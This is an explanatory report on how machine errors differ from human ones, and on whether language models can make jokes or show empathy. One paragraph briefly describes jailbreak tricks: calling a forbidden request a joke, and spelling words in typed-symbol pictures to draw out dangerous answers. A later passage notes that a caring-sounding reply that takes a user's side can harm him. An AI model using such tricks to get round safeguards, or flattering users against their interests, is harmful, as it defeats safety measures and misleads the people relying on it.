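Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the machine's answers. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw 48 pictures one at a time and chose between the machine's label and a label taken at random from the other pictures. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They might have done this just by matching colours, since an orange blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel.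 So in the second experiment, the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the picture it had labelled a bagel. Participants still tended to prefer the machine's first choice for 71% of the pictures.

In later experiments, participants guessed the machine's answers more often than chance for images of static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and textured objects seen from several angles. They also agreed with the machine more often than chance when the experimenters asked only "What is this?" and didn't mention a machine.

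With 48 labels to choose from, a participant could beat chance and still disagree with the machine about most pictures. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and ran further experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of pictures and the design of the experiment. Zhou and Firestone's result shows that people given a list of possible answers can find some hint of the machine's answer in many adversarial images, but it doesn't show that they see a robin where the machine reports one.

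They also suggest a reason why the machine's answers look so odd. People distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking there is a dog in the sky. The network had to choose a label from its list and could not answer that the image was a pattern somewhat like a bagel. A person who had to choose from the same list would also have called it a bagel.

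Other adversarial images contain changes too faint to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes often add patterns that are useful for classifying real pictures, although people can't make sense of them. To test this, they altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, mistaking a dog for a cat, for example. They then labelled each altered picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on the results. To a person, the training set was full of wrong labels. Yet according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, networks trained this way did well on new, unaltered photographs. The new network could have learned to recognise real cats only from the faint patterns, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

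*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which the visible content of the pictures was systematically tied to the wrong labels. The network still learned from the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also found that networks trained on pictures with such patterns removed were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

The two studies mostly concern different pictures, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. One found that people can guess what the machine saw, and the other found that the machine uses patterns people can't understand. Zhou and Firestone chose images with visible patterns. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda in which researchers changed every pixel very slightly. They add that people may fail at this because of their eyes rather than their concepts. Some of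 the changes are too small to change how a screen displays any pixel.

There is also some evidence that the faint patterns aren't entirely foreign to us. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are closely linked to features people recognise. In an experiment reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who saw pictures very briefly made more errors when the pictures had been altered, although the researchers had built features of human eyesight into their method of altering them.

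It's also unclear how much the patterns have to do with cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the patterns are much less useful to networks trained without labels, so some may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some adversarial images use no such pattern and only exploit a blind spot in one network; in those cases there is no reasoning for anyone to understand.

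A faint pattern that reliably occurs in pictures of cats is about the best candidate for an alien concept in these experiments. A police officer can't smell the trail her dog is following, but she understands that it is following one. Once researchers know that a network has picked up a faint pattern in pictures of cats, they understand in roughly the same way why it mistook a picture of a dog for a cat, though they couldn't have predicted the mistake by looking at the picture.

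### Mistakes that come from predicting text

Some odd mistakes in language models make sense given their training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. One of their tasks was a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that "cat" might become "dbu". A person working letter by letter could decode "mat the on sat cat the" as easily as "the cat sat on the mat". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

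The same reasoning predicts that models will do better on some tasks than on others that people find equally hard. Multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 is no harder for a person than multiplying it by 7/5 and adding 31. But GPT-4 was much better at the first calculation, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the internet.

In 2024 popular chatbots often claimed that "strawberry" contains two r's. Anyone who can spell the word will find it hard to imagine making that mistake, but it makes sense once one learns that the network receives tokens rather than letters. Newer reasoning models usually avoid it, for instance by spelling the word out first. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy and colleagues (2024) retested their own tasks on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate when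 the answer was likely text, and it wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was unlikely. Newer models also do better on Ullman's altered stories, though the best ones still get a few wrong. The tendency behind these mistakes has lasted longer than the particular examples, which go out of date quickly.

The same tendency may also cause some human mistakes. Many people accept the invalid argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. They reject it when "roses" is replaced with "cats", although the form of the argument is the same. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models were also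 influenced by whether a conclusion was believable.

Perhaps the models learned this bias from human arguments. Or perhaps "roses are flowers" is a more likely sentence than "cats are flowers", and the same tendency to favor likely text that caused GPT-4's decoding errors would make a model look human here. A mistake that people also make is therefore only modest evidence that a machine reasons as they do, and a mistake that nobody would make is only modest evidence that we can't understand its reasoning.

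### Alike from model to model, erratic on long tasks

Language models resemble one another in their mistakes, as the image networks did in 2020. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another, at least roughly double the baseline rate. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that question difficulty explains little of this.

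Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

A single model can also make different mistakes each time it attempts the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing error into two parts:

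error = bias² + variance

A system's *bias* is how far its average answer is from the right one, and its *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. A clock that is always ten minutes slow has a bias of 10 minutes and no variance, so its error (the bias squared plus the variance) is 100. Anyone can correct it by adding ten minutes. Another clock is six minutes slow on average, and its readings typically stray eight minutes from that average. Its error is 36 + 64, which is also 100, but 64% of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

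Researchers put the same questions to models at least 30 times each, in tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic but about as accurate. Larger versions of one model, Qwen3, were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though the second result was less clear.

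These results are compatible with the finding that models make similar mistakes. On a short multiple-choice question, every model may choose the same wrong answer. A programming task that takes 50 steps can go wrong in far more ways, and an early difference can lead to a very different result. No comparable figure exists for people, because a person asked the same hard question 30 times would remember earlier attempts.

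### Whether strange mistakes are harder to guard against

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that society has learned to guard against human error and will need new methods for machines. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired people make mistakes, and hospital staff mark a patient's limb before surgery to prevent an operation on the wrong one. Such precautions work because we know roughly when people go wrong. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, their mistakes tend to cluster, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders say that a language model makes mistakes at seemingly random times and is just as confident when it is wrong. It might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

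Models make mistakes in different places than people do, but their mistakes follow a pattern. McCoy and colleagues predicted where models would fail before testing them, and one model's failures are a good predictor of another's. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could often give fairly accurate probabilities that their answers were right, if researchers asked in a suitable format. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. A model may therefore have some information about its own reliability that its confident prose doesn't convey.

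Schneier and Sanders also list ways the models are like us. Slight changes in a question's wording alter their answers, as happens with people in opinion polls, and some models retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. Some tricks that make models break their rules, such as claiming that a forbidden request is only a joke, would also work on people. But one group of researchers got dangerous answers by spelling out words in pictures made of typed symbols, a trick that is unlikely to work on a person.

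Machine mistakes differ from human ones, but they aren't necessarily harder to guard against. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in different words, which a human expert wouldn't tolerate. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts makes errors less erratic, but this doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Asking a second model may not help either, because it may well make the same mistake.

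The strangeness of a machine's errors helps a human checker, because a person and a machine could catch more of each other's mistakes the less alike those mistakes are. If each is right about 80% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 4 cases out of 100. If their errors overlap somewhat, with a κ of 0.25, both will be wrong in 8, and if they always fail together, in 20. But this assumes that the person judges every case independently. An editor who reads a machine's fluent report and checks only the passages where a human author would have struggled will miss an invented date in an easy paragraph.

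### Which kinds of understanding suffer

Strange mistakes harm predictive understanding most. A manager who has seen a new employee draft a difficult contract can trust him to copy an address. She can't assume the same of a language model, because its abilities are so uneven. People can learn to predict some of these mistakes. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, participants got better at guessing the machine's answers with practice, and people who use a model every day presumably learn some of its weaknesses. Erratic mistakes on long tasks are harder to predict, since even someone who knew the model's average performance exactly couldn't say what it would do on a given attempt.

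Interpretive understanding suffers in a less obvious way, because a strange mistake can make us doubt answers that were right. If a colleague who had talked sensibly about farming for an hour said that cabbages eat goats, we would wonder what he had meant by "eat" all along. We would usually decide that he had misspoken, because we know a lot about slips of the tongue. We have less experience with machines' mistakes, though knowing how a machine was trained can partly make up for that.

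Empathic understanding also suffers, since a person's memory of leaving a rook undefended doesn't help them understand the strawberry mistake. But such mistakes often improve mechanistic understanding. Psychologists have long studied optical illusions because errors in vision show how it works, and adversarial images led Ilyas and colleagues to patterns they would not have found by watching networks recognise cats correctly.

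## Whether people and machines can share a joke

Many jokes depend on the listener taking a sentence one way, discovering that it makes better sense another way, and enjoying the mistake. Turing included a sense of humour in his list of things that people said machines would never have. Jokes are a demanding test of shared understanding, because a joke that needs explaining has partly failed, even if the listener then understands it.

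"Why did the tomato turn red? Because it saw the salad dressing." To get this joke, a listener has to know that tomatoes redden as they ripen and people redden when embarrassed. She also has to know that "dressing" means both a sauce and putting on clothes, and that it's awkward to walk in on someone getting dressed. Finally, she has to accept, as people do in riddles, that a tomato can see.

Someone might be able to do four things with this joke: produce it, recognise it as a joke and judge how good it is, explain it, and find it funny. People can often do one without the others. A five-year-old may tell it without knowing why the adults smile, and a listener may laugh without being able to explain it. A comedy writer on her tenth draft may know which version will get a laugh long after she has stopped finding it funny.

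Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, and it told this one 122 times: "Why did the tomato turn red? Because it saw the salad dressing." When they showed it the joke and asked what kind of sentence it was, it correctly called it a joke. It explained that "dressing" can mean a sauce or dressing up, and that the tomato saw a nice-looking salad and blushed. Jentzsch and Kersting accepted its explanations for 23 of the 25 jokes it told most often, including this one. That seems generous, because the explanation doesn't mention that the salad had no clothes on, which is why the tomato was embarrassed. ChatGPT may have missed this because it has no body to cover, or it may have left it out, as a polite person might, because its developers had trained it to avoid sexual remarks.

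### What the theories of humour require

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) lists three families of theories about why things are funny, which trace humour to feeling superior to somebody, to the release of a constraint, or to incongruity. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of the incongruity theory, in which a joke breaks an expectation and then offers a new reading that makes sense of the odd part. In the tomato joke, the answer seems irrelevant until the listener hears "dressing" as a verb.

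None of this seems to require feelings. A machine that forms expectations, detects when they fail and finds a second reading could recognise the joke and explain it. It could also produce jokes by starting from a word with two readings. But being amused takes more than resolving an incongruity, because people resolve incongruities all day without being amused. A woman who finds her keys in the fridge and remembers putting them down there to pick up the milk has made sense of something odd, and she may only be annoyed. The theory has to add something, such as pleasure or playfulness, and then we have to ask again whether a machine could have it.

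The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010 that people are amused by *benign violations*, which seem wrong and harmless at the same time. For example, the pun "I saw the salad dressing" suggests watching someone dress, which breaks a social rule but does no harm to a salad. On this theory, a machine without feelings could learn what people consider wrong and what they consider harmless, and use that knowledge to produce, recognise and explain jokes. But it couldn't find them funny, because nothing would seem wrong or harmless to a being that didn't care about anything.

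### Producing jokes

ChatGPT told a narrow range of jokes in early 2023. Of the 1,008 jokes that Jentzsch and Kersting collected from it, over 90% were the same 25, all of which were already on the internet. Some of the others were botched combinations of known jokes. In one known joke, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another, a man puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. ChatGPT twice combined these into a joke about a man who put his money in the blender to make time fly.

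Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, suggest that such a vague request invites stale jokes. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 and 105 people more specific tasks, such as naming a little-known room in the White House or telling a friend how badly she sings. Another 200 people rated the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.63 and the human writers' averaged 2.20. ChatGPT outscored 63% to 87% of the human writers, depending on the kind of task, and did best at insults.

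In a second experiment, 217 students rated satirical headlines in the same way. Headlines from *The Onion*, a professional satirical publication, averaged 2.49, and those ChatGPT wrote after seeing 50 of them averaged 2.37. The difference was not statistically significant, though more students preferred *The Onion*'s headlines than ChatGPT's. The students' favourite headline was ChatGPT's "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly." All these averages are below the middle of the scale, so the experiments show that a machine could match people at being mildly amusing in a sentence or two.

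Professional comedians have been less impressed. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Piotr Mirowski and others in which stand-up comedians often found language models' material generic or bland. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) reports a common explanation, that safety training removes the surprise and edge many jokes need. ChatGPT's success with insults is some evidence against this. The comedians and the raters may have wanted different things, since a headline that makes a student smile may be no use to a comedian who has to fill an hour on stage.

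Training a model on good jokes doesn't always make it funnier. *HumorGen* (2026) describes a small model whose jokes became much worse after it was trained on 998 jokes by Shaun Eli, a professional comedian. It began turning news stories into riddles. One was about why the House of Representatives avoided a censure vote, and the answer involved a resolution that "got hung in the hallway", which sounds like a pun but has no obvious second meaning. The researchers attribute the decline to the difference between jokes written to be performed and jokes written to be read. *HumorRank* (2026), which used language models to judge jokes by nine other models, found that joke quality was associated with techniques such as conciseness and escalation, not just with model size. Some small models trained for comedy matched much larger ones.

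### Recognising a good caption

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. One cartoon showed enormous coffee mugs, and the winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" Hessel and colleagues turned 14 years of these contests into tests. In the matching test, a model had to pick a cartoon's caption from five options, four of which came from other contests. The best model that worked from the pictures got 62% right, while three people got 94%. GPT-4 got 84.5%, but it was given written descriptions of the cartoons instead of the pictures.

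In the ranking test, the model had to pick the better of two captions for the same cartoon. GPT-4 agreed with *The New Yorker*'s editors 68% of the time, and the three people did so 65% of the time. GPT-4's lead is weak evidence that it got the jokes, because a smaller model also scored 65% without any information about the cartoon. Editors presumably favour a certain style of sentence, which a system can learn without getting the joke. GPT-4 did worse than the people at predicting which captions a large crowd of readers preferred, scoring 73% against their 84%.

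Vural and colleagues gave later systems similar tests and two harder ones, in which both captions came from the crowd's ranking. They compared OpenAI's o3, working from the pictures, with one professional caption writer and 21 other people.

| | Matching | Top 10 or about 1,000th | About 30th or about 300th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Professional | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Other people | 53% | 55% | 52% |
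| o3 | 83% | 69% | 55% |

Machines no longer need a written description to match captions fairly well. The last column shows little about any of them, because the captions are so close in quality that people disagree about which is better. The professional did worse than guessing there, but that doesn't imply a poor sense of humour. Vural and colleagues think experts value originality, while crowds prefer jokes that more people will get.

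Zhou and colleagues found that a model can learn which cartoon captions a crowd prefers. At first, GPT-4o picked the crowd's favourite over a caption ranked around 1,000th about 67% of the time. Telling it to judge as Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, didn't help. After training on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests, it scored 82.4% on new cartoons. Five experts averaged 78% on a smaller set of similar pairs. Mankoff himself scored 85.3%.

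People may also do badly at recognising humour from the words alone. In *From Punchlines to Predictions*, Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025) asked people and models to pick out the funny lines in transcripts of stand-up comedy. The best model scored 51% and the people scored 41%. Both scores may be low because a transcript leaves out the comedian's voice and timing.

### Explaining jokes and ruined jokes

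In Hessel and colleagues' study, judges preferred an explanation written by a person to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. GPT-4's explanations often got the scene wrong. In one cartoon, two cave dwellers in a hole looked at another in a cave, and the caption was about disliking modern architecture. GPT-4 identified the hole as the modern architecture. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues had o1-preview explain captions from corrected descriptions of the cartoons, and their humour expert judged that over 85% of its explanations captured the joke. The two studies used different measures, but the results suggest a large improvement.

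A model that explains good jokes well may also explain jokes that don't exist. In 2023 ChatGPT made up a joke about a cookie that went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", then explained it as a pun on "to get categorized". Zangari and Marcuzzo tested this weakness by ruining 200 puns. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", they replaced the last word with "wyvern" (another mythical beast), "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". They then asked seven models whether the result contained a pun.

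GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the sound-alike versions, such as "brag gone", and 59% of versions such as "prolong". The models had little trouble with ordinary sentences, but they tended to find puns in any sentence with a familiar opening, such as "Old bankers never die, they just..." Claude made a similar mistake when it treated the story of Adu's flower as a standard false-belief test.

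Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may mentally repair the damaged pun. People do this too when a friend spoils a well-known joke, and someone who heard "brag gone" might reasonably call it a failed pun. The study gives no human scores for the same sentences, so we can't tell how much better people would do. The models may struggle partly because they receive tokens, which don't directly represent how words are pronounced. Newer models may do better, as they have on altered stories about false beliefs.

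### Whether a joke needs a shared form of life

If language depends on a shared form of life, as Wittgenstein held, jokes arguably depend on it even more than other uses of language do. The tomato joke works because people cover their bodies and feel embarrassed. Telling a joke is also risky, because the teller looks foolish if nobody laughs and may lose a friend if the joke offends. When people do laugh, they learn that they find the same things awkward, and they may trust one another a little more. On this argument, a machine may handle jokes skilfully but can't share one, because it has no body to cover and, as far as anyone knows, no pride to hurt.

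Beethoven had once been able to hear, and anyone who makes this argument has to explain what a machine misses by never having been embarrassed. People miss jokes too. In Hessel and colleagues' study, three people matched 94% of the captions, but two of them were researchers on the study and the third knew the project. Having a body and a capacity for embarrassment evidently wasn't enough for the 21 people in the later study, who matched only 53%. Vural and colleagues think this was because they didn't know the genre.

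Missing knowledge can usually be supplied. One of Vural and colleagues' models missed a joke about Superman because it focused on the word "plane" and failed to interpret the catchphrase. A person who grew up without American comics could make the same mistake. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) includes a caption for a cartoon of someone selling hot dogs at the pyramids: "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?" A reader who has never kept kosher can look up the dietary rules and the biblical story of the Israelites' slavery in Egypt, which popular tradition connects with the pyramids. The joke will then make sense, as will others that rely on the same story.

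Other jokes fail between cultures even when everyone has the facts. A visitor may follow every word of a joke about his host's dead grandmother and find it cruel. He can learn that the family considers such jokes affectionate, and even learn to predict which ones will make them laugh, without laughing himself. The benign-violation theory explains this well, because he sees the violation but doesn't feel that it is harmless. After some years in the family he may start to laugh, but he was capable of amusement before he arrived. Nobody knows whether a language model has any capacity for amusement that learning could extend.

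A listener also doesn't need to share the embarrassment that a joke relies on. A naturist who has been comfortable without clothes for thirty years knows why the tomato blushed, and may laugh too. The argument from a shared form of life therefore gives little reason to think that machines can't produce, recognise or explain jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz suggest that knowing the patterns of comedy may be enough to write it, even for a system that feels no amusement.

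The argument is stronger about sharing a joke, if sharing one means that both sides are amused and each knows the other is. A person can laugh at a chatbot's joke without the chatbot being amused, and these experiments measured only what a machine wrote or chose, not whether it was amused. A chatbot's joke also involves less social risk, because the chatbot won't dwell on it later if it fails. But people often share jokes when little is at risk, including with strangers they'll never meet again, so risk may make a shared joke mean more without being necessary for one.

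### Jokes that only a machine would get

Jentzsch and Kersting remark that when ChatGPT tells an odd joke about machine learning, one could argue that it has a sense of humour different from ours. The joke may also just be bad. A machine's jokes about itself don't settle whether it has its own sense of humour either. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) instructs its AI comedian to offer "unexpected AI perspectives", but also to make a human audience laugh.

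Researchers couldn't rely on a machine's own report to find out whether it was amused by something that people weren't, because a model has read countless examples of people writing "haha" and might be imitating them. They could look for a pattern in the network that is active for good puns, captions and anecdotes, but not for ruined versions of them or for surprises that aren't funny. But that pattern might only represent what amuses people. It would be better evidence of amusement if it also affected the model's behaviour as amusement affects ours, for instance by making the model return to such material when it could choose any topic, and if the effect wore off when a joke was repeated. Even then, someone who thinks amusement has to be felt could reasonably doubt that the model was amused.

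The researchers could then search for material that strongly activated the pattern but that people didn't find funny. Some of it would probably activate the pattern by accident, like the coloured static that a network labelled a robin. If the model had a real sense of humour, the researchers should be able to study some examples and then predict its response to new ones. They should also be able to ruin a joke by removing its incongruity, just as replacing "dragon" with "tick" ruins the pun about fairy tales.

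Machines may already have the materials for jokes that people would miss. Adding the word "lack" to a request made Gemma and Gemini answer briefly, almost as if "lack" also meant "short". A sentence that played on both senses would be a pun only to these models, though that wouldn't show that they found it funny. People could get the pun once somebody explained the second sense, but they probably wouldn't laugh, just as readers often don't laugh at a pun explained in a translator's note. If the incongruity depended on an alien concept, people wouldn't get the joke even with an explanation.

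## Empathy between people and machines

A person can laugh at a chatbot's joke without wondering whether the chatbot is amused. People who are grieving or frightened tend to care more about whether the speaker feels what it says, and they may feel cheated if a message of sympathy comes from something that feels nothing.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) distinguishes three things that psychologists call empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing how another person sees their situation and feels about it. *Affective empathy* is sharing that feeling. *Empathic concern* is caring about the person enough to want to help. A vet who has put down hundreds of dogs may know how an owner feels, and stay late to talk to him, without feeling any grief herself. A con artist may know what a lonely widow feels and use it to rob her. A baby that cries because another baby is crying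 shares the distress but does not know why the other baby is upset.

A system without feelings could have cognitive empathy, at least if that is an ability, and tests of theory of mind suggest that language models have a fair amount of it. It couldn't have affective empathy, because that requires feeling something. Whether it could have empathic concern depends on what concern is. It could if concern is a steady tendency to notice distress and relieve it, even when this conflicts with other goals, but not if concern requires being pained by the other person's suffering.

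Cognitive empathy is close to interpretive understanding, in the sense used in this report. Empathic understanding draws on affective empathy and imagination, so it is the kind of understanding that machines seem most likely to lack.

### The argument that machines cannot empathise

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that no advance in computing could make a machine empathise with patients. The paper defines clinical empathy as using one's own emotions as a guide to imagine what a particular moment is like for a particular patient. It cites studies in which patients at first only hinted at their worries, for instance by saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and told the whole story once the doctor seemed to respond. Patients follow only about half of medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow them if they trust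 the doctor, and that trust depends partly on whether the doctor seems worried when they describe something worrying.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These benefits depend on the patient's sense that someone is paying attention to her and worrying about her.
2. That sort of attention depends on emotional resonance, in which the clinician's feelings respond to the patient's and guide what he notices and imagines.
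3. An AI system has no such emotions or motives, and can only represent the patient's situation and draw inferences about it.
4. So an AI system cannot empathise.
5. An imitation of empathy deceives patients who believe in it. For those who know what it is, it won't have the same benefits, and calling it empathy lowers what people expect of doctors and nurses.
6. So empathic AI is either impossible or unethical.

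Montemayor and colleagues say that their argument doesn't rely on machines lacking conscious experience. In their view, empathizing requires no special inner feeling, and attending to one's own feelings may even be a distraction. An empathizer only has to be an emotional being, and they allow that emotions might be a kind of judgement. The argument therefore depends heavily on its third premise.

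Montemayor and colleagues defend their view of empathy with a point from Wittgenstein. A person who says "My head aches" hasn't inferred her pain from her own behaviour. When we empathise with her, we also don't observe her face, recall what we feel when we look like that, and infer that she feels the same. They think a machine would have to rely on that kind of inference. But a language model doesn't reason from its own case either, because it learned about headaches from what people wrote and has no face or headaches of its own to compare. We need experiments, not a definition of empathy, to find out whether it has anything that works like an emotion or a motive.

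The first premise has a different weakness, because the studies measured what patients perceived. A doctor who seems attentive while thinking about something else might also hear the patient's whole story. *In praise of empathic AI*, by the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and others, therefore examines when *expressions* of empathy help or harm the people who receive them, whatever produces those expressions. The objection that such expressions deceive people also applies to the inattentive doctor, but not to a machine whose users know what it is.

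Montemayor and colleagues accept that patients might get something useful from a machine they knew to be a machine, as they might from an interactive diary. They doubt that it would have the benefits of empathy, but say this needs testing. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) suggests that how much real care matters will depend on the use. A care assistant may only need to help, but in psychotherapy or the long-term treatment of a chronic illness, it may be essential for patients to feel that someone truly cares about them.

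### Whether empathy has to cost something

The psychologist Anat Perry objects to machine empathy on other grounds. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, starts from the observation that people welcome a machine's sympathy until they learn where it came from. As Tagesson and Stenseke report, she gives two explanations. One is that knowing a machine wrote the words destroys any sense that somebody shares one's pain or joy. The other can be set out as an argument from cost:

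1. People have limited time and emotional energy.
2. So when someone spends them on you, she shows that you matter to her.
3. A machine's empathy costs it neither.
4. So a machine's empathy can't show that you matter to it, and much of what people value in empathy is missing.

Tagesson and Stenseke reply that empathy can be valuable whatever the recipient thinks of its source. A mother's empathy is good for her child even if the child has no view about whether it is genuine. That is true, but a child needs to be fed and held, while an adult who wants to know that he matters to somebody can't get that assurance from empathy he doesn't believe is genuine.

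Tagesson and Stenseke also cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another social group. They think the people who received those hugs wouldn't have valued them less if they had known that the huggers held this belief. They may be right, but each hug still took some time and courage, and the person giving it could have chosen not to.

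Their best reply is that a machine needn't be equally kind to everyone. A personal assistant could become attached to one user and respond to her differently from everyone else. Perry could object that the company would have attached it just as firmly to any other customer, so she can't learn anything about herself from its devotion. But a baby doesn't choose its mother on her merits either, and few mothers value its affection less because of that.

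Perry has since explained why it might matter that empathy takes effort. According to *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), a person's empathy changes what we expect of her, in particular how close we think we are to her and how committed we expect her to be in future. If a friend drives across town at midnight because your father has died, you have good reason to expect him at the funeral. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort went into telling a story and responding to it. The more human effort people perceived, the more empathy, trust and support they reported.

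This version of the argument also makes clearer what a machine's empathy lacks. A chatbot's kind reply predicts that it will reply just as kindly at any hour, which is more than most friends can promise, but it doesn't predict that anyone will be there in person for events such as a funeral.

### Machine replies that readers find compassionate

Machines' expressions of sympathy read well, whatever produces them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review from July 2026, describes a study in which clinicians compared answers to 195 questions that patients had posted on an internet forum. The clinicians didn't know who had written each answer. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', though doctors who answer strangers on a forum in their spare time may not be trying to sound warm. Most of the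 review's eight studies of empathy favored the AI tools, and one found no significant difference.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4 with more skilled human responders. They wrote ten short first-person descriptions of experiences, five good and five bad, and collected sympathetic replies from GPT-4 and people. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online participants. In the remaining experiments, they came from five volunteers trained to answer calls to a crisis line in Toronto. Participants read one human reply and one machine reply to each description and rated how compassionate each reply was, from 1 to 5.

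| Human writers | Participants | Machine's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected online participants | 54 | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| Selected online participants | 197 | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| Crisis responders | 247 | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| Crisis responders, all replies labelled | 58 | 3.91 | 3.41 |

In the second and third experiments, about half the participants knew which reply came from a machine. Knowing this reduced the machine's lead over the selected writers from 0.65 to 0.27 points, and its lead over the crisis responders from 0.83 to 0.38. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

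The crisis responders' replies scored no better than those of the untrained writers, so either their training does little to improve written sympathy or these ratings don't measure its effect. Only five responders took part, however, and the result may reflect those five more than their profession. They had also trained to help callers by telephone, where tone of voice and well-judged silences matter a lot.

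In the last experiment, participants also rated how responsive each reply was, including whether it paraphrased the experience, asked for more details, agreed with the writer's feelings and offered comfort. The machine's replies scored higher on this too, which partly explained why they seemed more compassionate. A language model can easily do all these things every time, whereas a tired person may skip some.

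High ratings for a machine's replies show that it can write what a sympathetic person would write. They are some evidence of cognitive empathy, because a reply that badly misjudged the situation would probably score low. But a general enough reply fits many situations, so it could score well without showing that the machine understood this one. In a better test, people would privately write down what they had felt, and researchers would compare that with what the machine said they felt.

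The ratings are almost no evidence of affective empathy, since a good novelist could write the same replies in a cheerful mood. Concern shows in what someone does over time, and sounding caring can even conflict with it. A man describing a quarrel with his wife may find the reply that takes his side the most caring, and that reply may harm his marriage. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for research on patients' health, missed diagnoses and long-term relationships with doctors, as well as on how replies sound.

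### What a label changes

The raters in those experiments judged replies to other people. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, asked participants about their own emotional situations and sent them replies. A language model wrote the replies, but some participants were told that a person had. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a person had written them. They valued the replies less if they suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI.

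The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. People may be reacting sensibly to such replies, because "I feel your pain" is false if the writer feels nothing, whereas "That sounds like an exhausting month" can be true whoever writes it.

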